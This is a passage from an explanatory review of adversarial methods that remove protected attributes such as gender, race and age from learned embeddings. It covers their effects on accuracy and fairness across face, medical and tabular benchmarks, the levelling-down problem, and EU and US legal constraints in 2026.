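| Pose | 84 → 84 | 68 → 12 | 88 → 39 | 99 → 57 | – |

Only the age classifier became less accurate, losing 5 points, compared with 0.8 when gender was the only attribute to hide. Alvi and colleagues point out that it was also the one trained on data with a strong gender bias. After removal, accuracy in predicting the hidden attributes was within 5 points of chance for nine of the twelve. These figures appear to come from the adversaries used in training, so a new attacker might have recovered more of the hidden information.

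### Facial expressions, with and without augmentation

Xu and colleagues used a confusion loss to hide gender, race and age from a network that recognises seven facial expressions. Their main dataset, RAF-DB, provided only 11,512 training images. The test set had a similar demographic mix to the training set and was 77% white. The researchers trained each network twice, once on the original photographs and once with data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, rotated and mirrored versions and adjusts the contrast.

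The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven expressions so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Group | Ordinary, no augmentation | Adversarial, no augmentation | Ordinary, augmented | Adversarial, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 65.3 | 62.5 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Women | 63.5 | 61.0 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| Caucasian | 65.9 | 63.4 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| African-American | 68.1 | 58.4 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
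| Asian | 60.0 | 54.4 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Aged 0–3 | 63.6 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 65.0 |
| Aged 4–19 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 69.9 |
| Aged 20–39 | 65.9 | 62.9 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Aged 40–69 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| Aged 70+ | 51.3 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 62.2 |

Removal lowered accuracy for every group except the oldest when the network was trained without data augmentation, but raised it for eight of the ten groups with augmentation. Overfitting is a likely reason for the difference, since a network trained against an adversary while learning to recognize seven expressions may need more varied examples. Augmentation alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy by about 7 points, a larger change than removal made for most groups.

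Whether removal lowered overall accuracy depends on the averaging method. With augmentation, removal raised accuracy on angry faces from 73.8% to 81.0% but lowered it on neutral faces, which are four times as common, from 87.6% to 82.1%. Xu and colleagues describe the ordinary augmented network as very slightly the best overall, presumably because they counted every face equally.

The fairness score is the accuracy of the worst group divided by that of the best. Across six combinations of gender and race, removal raised it from 74.8% to 87.7% with augmentation. Accuracy for the worst group, Asian women, rose from 65.6% to 69.0%, but accuracy for African-American women, the best group in the ordinary network, fell from 87.6% to 74.6%. If it had stayed at 87.6%, the score would have risen only to 78.8%, so most of the improvement came from that drop.

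That group is also very small. The test set contains 204 African-Americans of both sexes, and only five of them look fearful, so the result for one fearful face changes the average for all African-Americans by nearly 3 points. Children aged 0 to 3 have only two angry faces, and each accounts for 7 points of that group's accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn that results for such groups are likely to be unstable.

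On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling, removal made almost no difference. With augmentation, removal left accuracy at 92.9% and raised the fairness score across gender and age from 95.5% to 96.3%. Without augmentation, it lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.8% and the fairness score from 96.9% to 96.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that there was little for removal to improve because the dataset was large, the task was easy, and the groups were less uneven than in RAF-DB.

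### Colour, greyscale and separate heads

Removing an attribute doesn't always improve accuracy, even on a balanced test set. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) introduces CIFAR-10S, a skewed version of CIFAR-10 in which the attribute to hide is whether a picture is in colour. For five of the ten kinds of object, 95% of the training pictures are in colour and the rest are greyscale. For the other five, the proportions are reversed. The test set contains every picture in both colour and greyscale, so a network that uses colour as a clue to the object makes more mistakes.

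The skew affected the ordinary network, which classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly. A network trained only on greyscale pictures scored 93.0% on the same test. Wang and colleagues then compared several remedies. The table gives accuracy averaged over colour and greyscale pictures.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 |
| Rare combinations shown more often (oversampling) | 89.1 |
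| Adversary with confusion loss | 83.8 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal and projection | 84.1 |
| One classifier for all 20 combinations of object and colour, corrected for the skew | 90.3 |
| Separate heads for colour and greyscale | 92.0 |

Both adversaries made the network less accurate and more biased, with bias measured by how unevenly it predicted each object across the colour and greyscale versions of the same pictures. They removed the attribute only partly. A linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, while chance would give 50%.

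Wang and colleagues argue that hiding colour also destroyed information about the objects. Their plots of the embeddings showed that adversarial training had mixed colour with greyscale but also blurred the boundaries between objects. They also trained a network only on colour pictures, so that colour could not help it to identify objects. A linear classifier could still use its embeddings to tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. If features useful for recognising objects also reveal colour, an encoder can't hide colour without weakening some of them.

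This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The ordinary network trained for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, while the adversarial ones trained for 500 epochs with the Adam optimiser, so some of the 4 to 5 point drop in accuracy may come from the change of optimiser. The drop did recur when Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale pictures with pictures of the same objects from the ImageNet dataset. Ordinary training scored 79.4%, the two adversarial networks 74.1% and 73.1%, and separate heads 83.5%.

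The separate heads share one encoder. During training, each picture updates only the head for its own version, colour or greyscale. At test time, the network adds the two heads' scores for each object and picks the object with the highest total. Suppose a colour picture shows a frog, and the training data had few colour pictures of frogs but many of cars. The colour head might score "car" 3.0 and "frog" 2.5, while the greyscale head, trained on many frogs, scores "car" 1.0 and "frog" 3.0. The totals are 4.0 for "car" and 5.5 for "frog", so the network picks "frog". Using only the head that matches the picture gave 88.9% accuracy, hardly better than ordinary training.

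Adding the scores lets the network run without a person's group as input at test time. But separate heads leave the attribute in the embedding, so a head added later can still use it.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, where they trained a network to recognise 39 attributes and evaluated it on 34. On average, 80% of the faces with a given attribute belonged to one gender. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks faces with an attribute above those without it, and weighted the faces with each attribute so that men and women counted equally. The score was 74.7% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the adversary, 76.3% with separate heads and 77.6% with oversampling. The adversary also amplified the link between attributes and gender in the network's predictions slightly more than ordinary training did, while separate heads and oversampling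 reduced it.

The adversarial network may have lost those 2.8 points while removing little gender information, because Wang and colleagues searched over many settings and chose the most precise network among those where a gender classifier's accuracy fell by at least 1%. Separate heads improved results on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every one where at least 80% of the positive training faces belonged to one gender. For less skewed attributes, the harm from training each head on fewer examples could outweigh the benefit of separating them.

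### Adversaries in medical imaging in 2026

Recent medical studies report smaller losses in accuracy. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) trained a model to detect the eye disease glaucoma from retinal scans. They started from CLIP and trained it further on 10,000 scans with clinical notes, hiding race, gender, ethnicity and language at the same time.

FairEnc combines three methods. A language model rewrites each clinical note, either without demographic details or with random ones, and the text encoder learns to give all versions of a note similar embeddings. A second loss penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the image embedding and the attributes. The third is an adversary with one head for each attribute.

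Their ablation shows what the adversary contributes. Each cell in the table gives the result without the adversary, then with it. All figures are in percent or percentage points, averaged over three runs, and the gaps are also averaged over the four attributes.

| Other methods in use | AUROC | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten notes | 70.7 → 75.0 | 9.9 → 7.0 | 14.8 → 14.1 |
| Information penalty | 73.1 → 72.9 | 9.4 → 7.8 | 15.0 → 12.7 |
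| Both | 73.9 → 74.0 | 6.4 → 5.1 | 10.3 → 8.7 |

The adversary narrowed both gaps in all three comparisons, and AUROC hardly changed in two of them. But the full model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, so these averages can't rule out a drop of a point or two.

The benefit also depended on the adversary's weight. Elhabebe and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, and the table shows the results for 1. At the other four weights, both gaps were wider than with no adversary. For example, the odds gap was 14.2 points at 0.5 and 16.0 at 2. Nothing in the method explains why fairness should improve only at a weight of 1, so either the method needs very precise tuning or much of the difference is chance.

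The results also depended on which attributes were hidden. Hiding only race gave an AUROC of 73.3%, but hiding race and language together gave 61.9%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Elhabebe and colleagues suggest this happened because glaucoma was much more common in some race and language groups than in others, while its rates were more even across gender and ethnicity.

The full FairEnc method had a higher AUROC than CLIP on the original dataset (75.6% versus 73.7%), but a lower one on 1,158 colour photographs of retinas from another hospital population, in Egypt (71.7% versus 75.1%). Both tests froze each image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. FairEnc did narrow the fairness gaps on the Egyptian photographs, including those between age groups, although it had not been trained to hide age.

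Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, compared gradient reversal with methods that reweight the training examples. The two datasets were 3,300 eye scans for detecting glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for detecting three conditions. They measured unfairness as 1 minus the average of two ratios: the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's, and the same ratio for false positive rates. The table gives this disparity, averaged over age, race and sex, and the change in AUROC from ordinary training. Ordinary training scored 0.845 on the eye scans and 0.749 on the X-rays.

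| Method | Eye scans: AUROC change | Eye scans: disparity | X-rays: AUROC change | X-rays: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.354 | – | 0.254 |
| Gradient reversal | −0.008 | 0.290 | −0.010 | 0.154 |
| More weight on the worst group (GDRO) | −0.011 | 0.323 | −0.008 | 0.163 |
| More weight on earlier mistakes (JTT) | −0.061 | 0.273 | −0.015 | 0.156 |
| Rebalanced batches (FairBatch) | −0.028 | 0.330 | −0.009 | 0.195 |
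| Kurian and colleagues' own penalty | −0.006 | 0.226 | −0.007 | 0.127 |

Gradient reversal lowered AUROC by about 0.01 on both datasets. This was a smaller drop than with any of the reweighting methods on the eye scans, and about average on the X-rays. The standard errors of the disparities are mostly around 0.05, so the study can't show that gradient reversal was fairer than reweighting. Kurian and colleagues' penalty did best on both datasets. It raises the scores of positive cases in the group most at risk of missed diagnoses and lowers the scores of negative cases in the group most at risk of false alarms. It is not designed to remove the attribute from the embedding.

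### Benchmarks against well-tuned ordinary training

Papers that introduce a method usually tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Benchmarks are designed to compare methods on equal terms. MEDFAIR (2023) did this for medical datasets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) extended the comparison to seven image datasets and used more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. It searched for the best optimiser, learning rate and other settings separately for each method on each dataset.

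The adversarial method was LAFTR, from Madras and colleagues. The table shows the change in points relative to tuned ordinary training, averaged over five runs. Accuracy is AUROC for the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. The odds score is 100 when a model satisfies equalized odds, so a positive change is an improvement.

| Dataset (target, attribute) | LAFTR, accuracy | LAFTR, odds score | Resampling, accuracy | Separate heads, accuracy |
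|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair, gender) | −0.02 | −0.76 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| UTKFace (gender, race) | +0.42 | −0.18 | −0.05 | −1.07 |
| FairFace (ethnicity, gender) | −0.32 | −1.49 | −1.36 | +0.27 |
| FACET (visible face, gender) | +3.19 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| HAM10000 (malignancy, age) | −1.64 | +6.49 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Fitz17k (malignancy, skin type) | +1.21 | −1.24 | +1.02 | −0.11 |
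| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | +0.09 | +1.69 | +1.72 | −10.99 |

LAFTR was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on average, but it improved equalized odds on only two of the seven datasets. It lost the most accuracy on one of those two, HAM10000. The way Tan and colleagues selected models partly explains why accuracy didn't fall on average. Among the trained versions of each method, they preferred one that was at least as accurate as ordinary training for both groups, and they didn't select for equalized odds. They would usually have passed over a version that hid the attribute more thoroughly but lost more accuracy.

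Separate heads were the best method on CIFAR-10S, but they lost 11 points of accuracy on Waterbirds, another dataset where the background misleads the classifier. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10S result therefore doesn't show that separate heads are generally better than an adversary.

RandAugment, an augmentation method that wasn't designed for fairness, gave the most consistent improvement. It raised accuracy or AUROC on all seven datasets, although the accuracy gap between groups widened on some. Tan and colleagues also found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights affected both accuracy and fairness, so comparisons that fix these settings for all methods can be misleading.

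Tabular data gives similar but noisier results. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image datasets with methods that change the training procedure. A single setting could control the balance between accuracy and fairness for most methods, but not for adversarial training. The best balance came from a penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that FairSplit also uses.

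Small drops in accuracy reported in older papers are hard to interpret. Published accuracies on the Adult census data differed by as much as 17 points because the papers prepared and split the data differently. On the German credit data, Han, Chi and colleagues trained an ordinary network ten times with different splits and random seeds. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points, and its odds gap between men and women was 14 points with a standard deviation of nearly 12. They advise against using this dataset to assess fairness. One run on it can't establish a drop of one or two points, although the ten-point drop Sarhan and colleagues reported is larger than this variation.

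*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports more precise figures for adversarial debiasing on three datasets. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.8% on the first, from 80.4% to 78.0% on the second and from 66.3% to 65.9% on the third. Disparate impact, usually defined as the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions, rose from 0.82, 0 and 0.70 to between 1.00 and 1.03. Accuracy fell most on the second dataset, where the ratio of 0 means that the ordinary model gave one group no positive predictions. A separate model that adjusted the finished predictions did almost as well, with accuracy within 0.1 points of adversarial debiasing on every dataset.

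Other tabular comparisons are less favourable to adversaries. *FairContrast* (2025) tested adversarial forgetting on the Adult, German and Heritage Health data and found that it achieved smaller parity gaps only with a significant loss of accuracy. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records with noise added to protect privacy. The most reliable methods were reweighing the examples before training and adjusting the predictions afterwards. Reweighing narrowed the gaps steadily but often reduced accuracy somewhat. Methods that changed the training itself preserved accuracy better but narrowed the gaps less.

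### What predicts whether removal costs accuracy

The table lists the main adversarial results. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Study | Data and target | Test set | Accuracy change | Fairness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvi and colleagues | Celebrity faces, age | Balanced by gender | −0.8 | Predicted ages of women and men closer (0.049 → 0.027) |
| Alvi and colleagues | Extremely skewed faces, gender | Balanced by gender and age | +16 and +20 | Predictions depend less on age |
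| Xu and colleagues | RAF-DB expressions, no augmentation | Similar to training | −2.8 men, −2.5 women | Score 76.7% → 83.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | RAF-DB expressions, augmented | Similar to training | +1.9 men, +0.3 women | Score 74.8% → 87.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | CelebA smiling, augmented | Standard | 0.0 | Score 95.5% → 96.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10S objects | Balanced by colour | −4.7 and −4.4 | Worse (bias 0.074 → 0.101 and 0.094) |
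| Wang and colleagues | CelebA, 34 attributes | Reweighted by gender | −2.8 (precision) | Worse (bias 0.010 → 0.019) |
| Elhabebe and colleagues | Glaucoma, adversary added last | Standard | +0.1 | Odds gap 10.3 → 8.7 points |
| Kurian and colleagues | Glaucoma and chest X-rays | Standard | −0.8 and −1.0 | Disparity 0.354 → 0.290 and 0.254 → 0.154 |
| Tan and colleagues | Seven image datasets | Standard | −1.6 to +3.2 | Odds score better on two of seven |

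Removing an attribute can raise accuracy only if the ordinary model makes mistakes because it relies on that attribute. In Alvi and colleagues' extreme training sets, relying on age lowered accuracy by about 30 points or more, so even incomplete removal could help a great deal. In CIFAR-10S, each object still had 250 training pictures in its rarer version, and the skew lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on colour pictures by only about 4 to 6 points. An adversary that damaged other features could easily lower accuracy by more than that.

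For the same pair of models, removal can lower or raise accuracy depending on the mix of people in the test set. Funke and colleagues trained smiling classifiers on faces where most men smiled and most women didn't. Ordinary training gave an average error rate of 4% on the common combinations of gender and smiling and 40% on the rare ones. With independence within labels, the rates were 9.5% and 24.5%. If the two common combinations are equally large, and so are the two rare ones, removal reduces accuracy when the rare combinations make up less than about 26% of the test faces and increases it when they make up more. A test set with the same skew as the training data would therefore show lower accuracy after removal, and a balanced one would show higher accuracy.

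Removing protected attributes seems to reduce accuracy mainly when training data are scarce. In RAF-DB, removal lowered accuracy for most groups until augmentation made the training images more varied. It had almost no effect on smile detection in CelebA, which has more than ten times as many images. But smile detection was also an easier task, and the model trained without removal was already accurate for both genders, so dataset size alone may not explain the difference.

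Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. FairEnc's adversary improved fairness at one weight and was associated with wider gaps at four others, and Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with a different optimiser from the network they were compared with. The rule for selecting models matters too. One that favours accuracy, like Tan and colleagues', will tend to pick models that lose little accuracy even if they still contain much of the attribute. A loss of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a score for how well a new attacker can recover the attribute from the same model, which most of these comparisons don't report.

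## Does removing the attribute make decisions fairer?

The main argument for removal is that an organisation that shares embeddings can't control what others build on them. If an embedding is independent of the protected attribute, every model built on it satisfies demographic parity, whereas correcting one model's predictions affects only that model.

### A test on ten new targets

Madras and colleagues tested how well LAFTR keeps predictions of new targets fair on the Heritage Health data, which contains insurance claims and physicians' records for more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was age, split at 70. The original target was whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of dying in the next several years, was above zero.

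They trained the encoder against an adversary for equalized odds, together with a decoder that kept information a later target might need. They then froze the encoder and used data from about 20,000 other patients to train and test ordinary classifiers for ten new targets. Each classifier predicted whether a patient had claimed for a particular group of conditions that year.

The table averages the results over the ten targets. The odds gap, in percentage points, is the difference in false positive rates between older and younger patients plus the difference in their false negative rates. The attacker tries to predict the age group, and always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time.

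| Training | Average odds gap | Targets on which it was fairest | Attacker's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each target, no removal | 26 | 0 | – |
| Encoder trained on the index, no removal | 24 | 1 | 78.7 |
| Encoder trained with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 23 | 1 | 78.4 |
| Encoder trained against an adversary that reads only the prediction | 25 | 1 | 78.6–78.7 |
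| LAFTR | 16 | 7 | 76.1 |

Making predictions fair on the original task did little to make them fair on new tasks, but training the encoder against an adversary that read the embedding helped considerably. Madras and colleagues reported that this method, LAFTR, gave an average relative improvement in fairness of about 20%, but their figures for the ten new targets give an average of about 40%. LAFTR lost only marginally more accuracy than the other encoders.

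But large gaps remained, including a 44-point gap for LAFTR on one group of conditions. LAFTR's equalized-odds guarantee also covers only predictions of the Charlson index. Older and younger patients with the same index may have similar embeddings even if those with the same new condition do not. Making the embeddings fully independent of age would guarantee demographic parity for the new targets, but not equalized odds. This encoder also took age as an input, so encoding a new patient would require knowing their age group.

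### Different treatment within a group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Such a model can narrow a gap between groups only by using other features that correlate with the attribute. If the attribute is sex, for example, the model may treat two women differently because of a trait irrelevant to the task.

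Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Among its 2,000 applicants, the men averaged 11 years' experience and the women 5, so it had hired far more men. The women also tended to have longer hair. The researchers then trained a model with a constraint that reduces the correlation between gender and the predictions. The model hired women and men at nearly the same rate by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years' experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

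To see how this works, suppose hair length averages 17.5 units for women and 7.8 for men, and the model scores each applicant as years of experience plus 0.6 times hair length. The average score is then 15.5 for women and 15.7 for men. A woman with 12 years' experience and a hair length of 3 scores 13.8, while a man with 8 years' experience and a hair length of 15 scores 17. If the model hires everyone who scores above 15.5, it rejects her and hires him. (The formulas printed in the paper give the longer hair to the men, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.)

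An adversarial encoder could learn to do the same thing, though Lipton and colleagues didn't test one. Gender can be predicted from experience alone, but it is much harder to predict from the sum of experience and a multiple of hair length. Adversarial training rewards the encoder for making gender harder to predict.

They found a milder version of the effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. They simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, because the university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates. On the test half of the data, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of those applicants were women, whose records resembled those of typical male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model can reach parity by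 favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantages women who apply to study machine learning.

The trick also distorts the scores more when the other features are poor proxies. If women's and men's hair differed by half as much, the model would need to give hair twice the weight to equalise the average scores, and the scores would reflect experience less. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) derives a general formula for this distortion in models of how students learn. It equals the squared gap between the two groups' average predictions, divided by a measure of how well the model's internal state explains group membership. If the state explains membership half as well, removing the same gap causes twice the distortion.

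Lipton and colleagues propose using the attribute openly and setting a separate threshold for each group. The employer would rank women and men separately by experience, then hire from the top of each list. Hair would play no part, and a more experienced woman would never lose her place to a less experienced one. They prove that if the probabilities behind the rankings are correct, then for any given pair of acceptance rates, no model without access to the attribute can be more accurate than the best pair of thresholds. The employer can also set the thresholds so that every woman the uncorrected model would have hired is still hired.

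In the admissions data, the uncorrected model admitted women at 71% of the rate for men. The constraint raised this to at most 78%, while thresholds raised it to about 100% and lowered accuracy by less than a further percentage point.

There are good replies to this argument. The argument concerns demographic parity, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly apply to criteria such as equal opportunity. In the hiring example, an embedding that recorded only whether an applicant had about ten years' experience would come close to satisfying equalized odds, and hair length would add no useful information. Group-specific thresholds correct only one decision, so they don't help an organisation that shares embeddings. They also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and using that information is often illegal.

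### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group is served worse. This is called levelling down, and in the strict sense it means that the worse-served group gains nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the Adult census data, for example, the model identified a smaller share of high-earning men than before and the same share of high-earning women.

FD-VAE narrowed its gap on wavy hair in much the same way. Removal made Xu and colleagues' facial expression network less accurate for nearly every group when they trained it without augmentation, but more accurate for most groups when they trained it with augmentation. Levelling down is therefore common, but removal doesn't always cause it.

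Equalized odds can cause levelling down because it requires groups to have the same error rates. Suppose that when a test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it can detect up to 90% of sick men but only 75% of sick women. The two groups must have the same detection rate, so at that false positive rate neither can exceed 75%. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) finds this pattern in a method that adjusts thresholds to satisfy equalized odds. Results for every subgroup fell by a similar amount, which is worse than levelling down in the strict sense. Setting thresholds openly, as Lipton and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't avoid the problem when the goal is equal error rates.

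Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing so that they reach different groups more evenly. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's metrics allow this because they don't require the total number of views to stay the same.

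Whether levelling down is bad depends on what people lose. If a bank has a fixed number of loans to give, a loan that one group loses goes to someone else, but missing a diagnosis in a man doesn't help women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects this to an old objection to egalitarianism, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that equality isn't worth having if it only makes the better-off worse off. The paper suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a method can't satisfy the requirement by making one group worse off.

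Tan and colleagues prefer models that are no less accurate for any group, which is a floor of this kind. A floor prevents levelling down, but it may leave little room to narrow the gap, and LAFTR rarely improved equalized odds in their benchmark. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* makes the same point about floors in general. They rule out some outcomes but don't show whether a gap can still be narrowed, or what would have to be given up to narrow it.

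### Tasks that may need the attribute

Some predictions seem to depend on the protected attribute for good reasons. The usual haemoglobin limit for anaemia is 13 grams per decilitre in men and 12 in women, so a level of 12.5 is below the limit for a man but not for a woman. A model with no information about the patient's sex can't apply the right limit.

However, a task can need the attribute as an input but not in the embedding. An encoder that receives the patient's sex could output the patient's level minus the limit for that sex, which is −0.5 for the man and +0.5 for the woman. This number is a better guide to anaemia than the raw level. It probably also reveals less about sex, because subtracting the limits removes much of the average difference between men and women.

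Differences in how common a disease is are harder to deal with. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and a scan shows a sign that is four times as likely in people who have it. The probability of disease is then 50% for an older patient and about 8% for a younger one. A prediction from an embedding that is fully independent of age can't reflect this difference. Independence given the diagnosis is less restrictive. If Z is independent of A given Y, Bayes' theorem gives

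log-odds of disease given Z and A = log-odds given A + log [P(Z | Y = 1) / P(Z | Y = 0)].

The last term is the evidence from the scan, and it is the same function of Z for both age groups. A doctor could therefore take a score that treats everyone's scan alike and add what is known about the patient's age. The final prediction would then depend on age explicitly. But if the disease looks different in older people, this kind of embedding has to discard those differences.

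The experiments on medical images give some support to both sides. Kurian and colleagues lost little accuracy when they used gradient reversal, but Elhabebe and colleagues' glaucoma model did much worse when they hid race and language together, perhaps because the disease was more common in some of those groups. A small loss is weak evidence that a diagnosis doesn't need the attribute, since the embedding may still have contained much of the information about the attribute.

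Outside medicine, hiding a real difference could deprive people of help. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* considers models of learning used to decide which students receive practice and support. If one group is behind because its schools were worse, a model that can no longer represent the gap may underestimate how much help those students need.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can satisfy parity for gender and for race while treating some combinations of the two very differently. Suppose an employer's model accepts 60% each of white men and Black women, but 20% each of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts 40% each of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants.

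An embedding can hide the same pattern. Suppose one of its numbers is 1 for white men and Black women and 0 for white women and Black men. That number is independent of gender and of race, so separate adversaries for gender and race would do no better than chance. A head could still use it to accept every white man and Black woman and reject everyone else. Neither Alvi and colleagues' separate adversaries nor the separate heads in FairEnc's adversary would detect this.

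The remedy is to train a single adversary to predict the combination of gender and race, which here has four values. If the embedding is independent of that combination, demographic parity holds across all four groups. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes produce 1,024 groups, and many of those will have few or no members in the training data.

Small groups also make unfairness harder to measure. When there are many of them, the lowest accuracy will be low partly by chance, and a different group may come last each time the model is trained. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* therefore recommends reporting which subgroup is worst off and how often that changes between random seeds. In its tests, the harm from threshold adjustment was no more concentrated in particular subgroups than noise could explain.

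### What the law allows

All of these methods need attribute labels for training, and auditors need them too. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to those labels.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organisations process special-category data to correct bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The regulation replaces that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers can already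 use this permission to prepare for the main obligations, which will apply to many high-risk systems only in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Article 4a permits such processing only exceptionally and where it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The organisation must

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation
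- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why the processing was necessary.

An adversary or a sensitive embedding used only in training fits these conditions fairly well, because the finished encoder doesn't need the labels. Setting a separate threshold for each ethnic group fits badly, since the company would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. The rules on deletion and sharing could also hinder repeated or external audits. Stored sensitive embeddings that reveal ethnicity may themselves count as special-category data.

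US credit law is stricter about collecting labels. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). A lender may ask as part of a self-test of its own compliance, but applicants may decline to answer. Mortgage lenders, however, generally have to collect race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring, so they have labels for an audit, while a credit card company may have none unless it runs a self-test.

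The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law allows it. This appears to rule out separate thresholds for women and men. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as a predictor, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. The rules don't mention training an adversary on race labels, so it is unclear whether that counts as considering race. Using labels from a self-test looks especially risky, because the official commentary bars lenders from using them to evaluate creditworthiness.

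The legal reason for closing gaps in outcomes has also weakened. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, states that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact. It took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A neutral-looking criterion now breaks the rule only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. The restriction on advantaging people could matter for removal, because a lender that deliberately trains a model to raise women's scores through something like hair length might be using such a proxy.

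Other laws still recognise disparate impact. In its rule, the CFPB notes that the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act and under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will have its biggest effects outside home lending, in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

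On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued to challenge the CFPB's rule. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued over a New Jersey rule that, unlike the CFPB's, recognises disparate impact. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.
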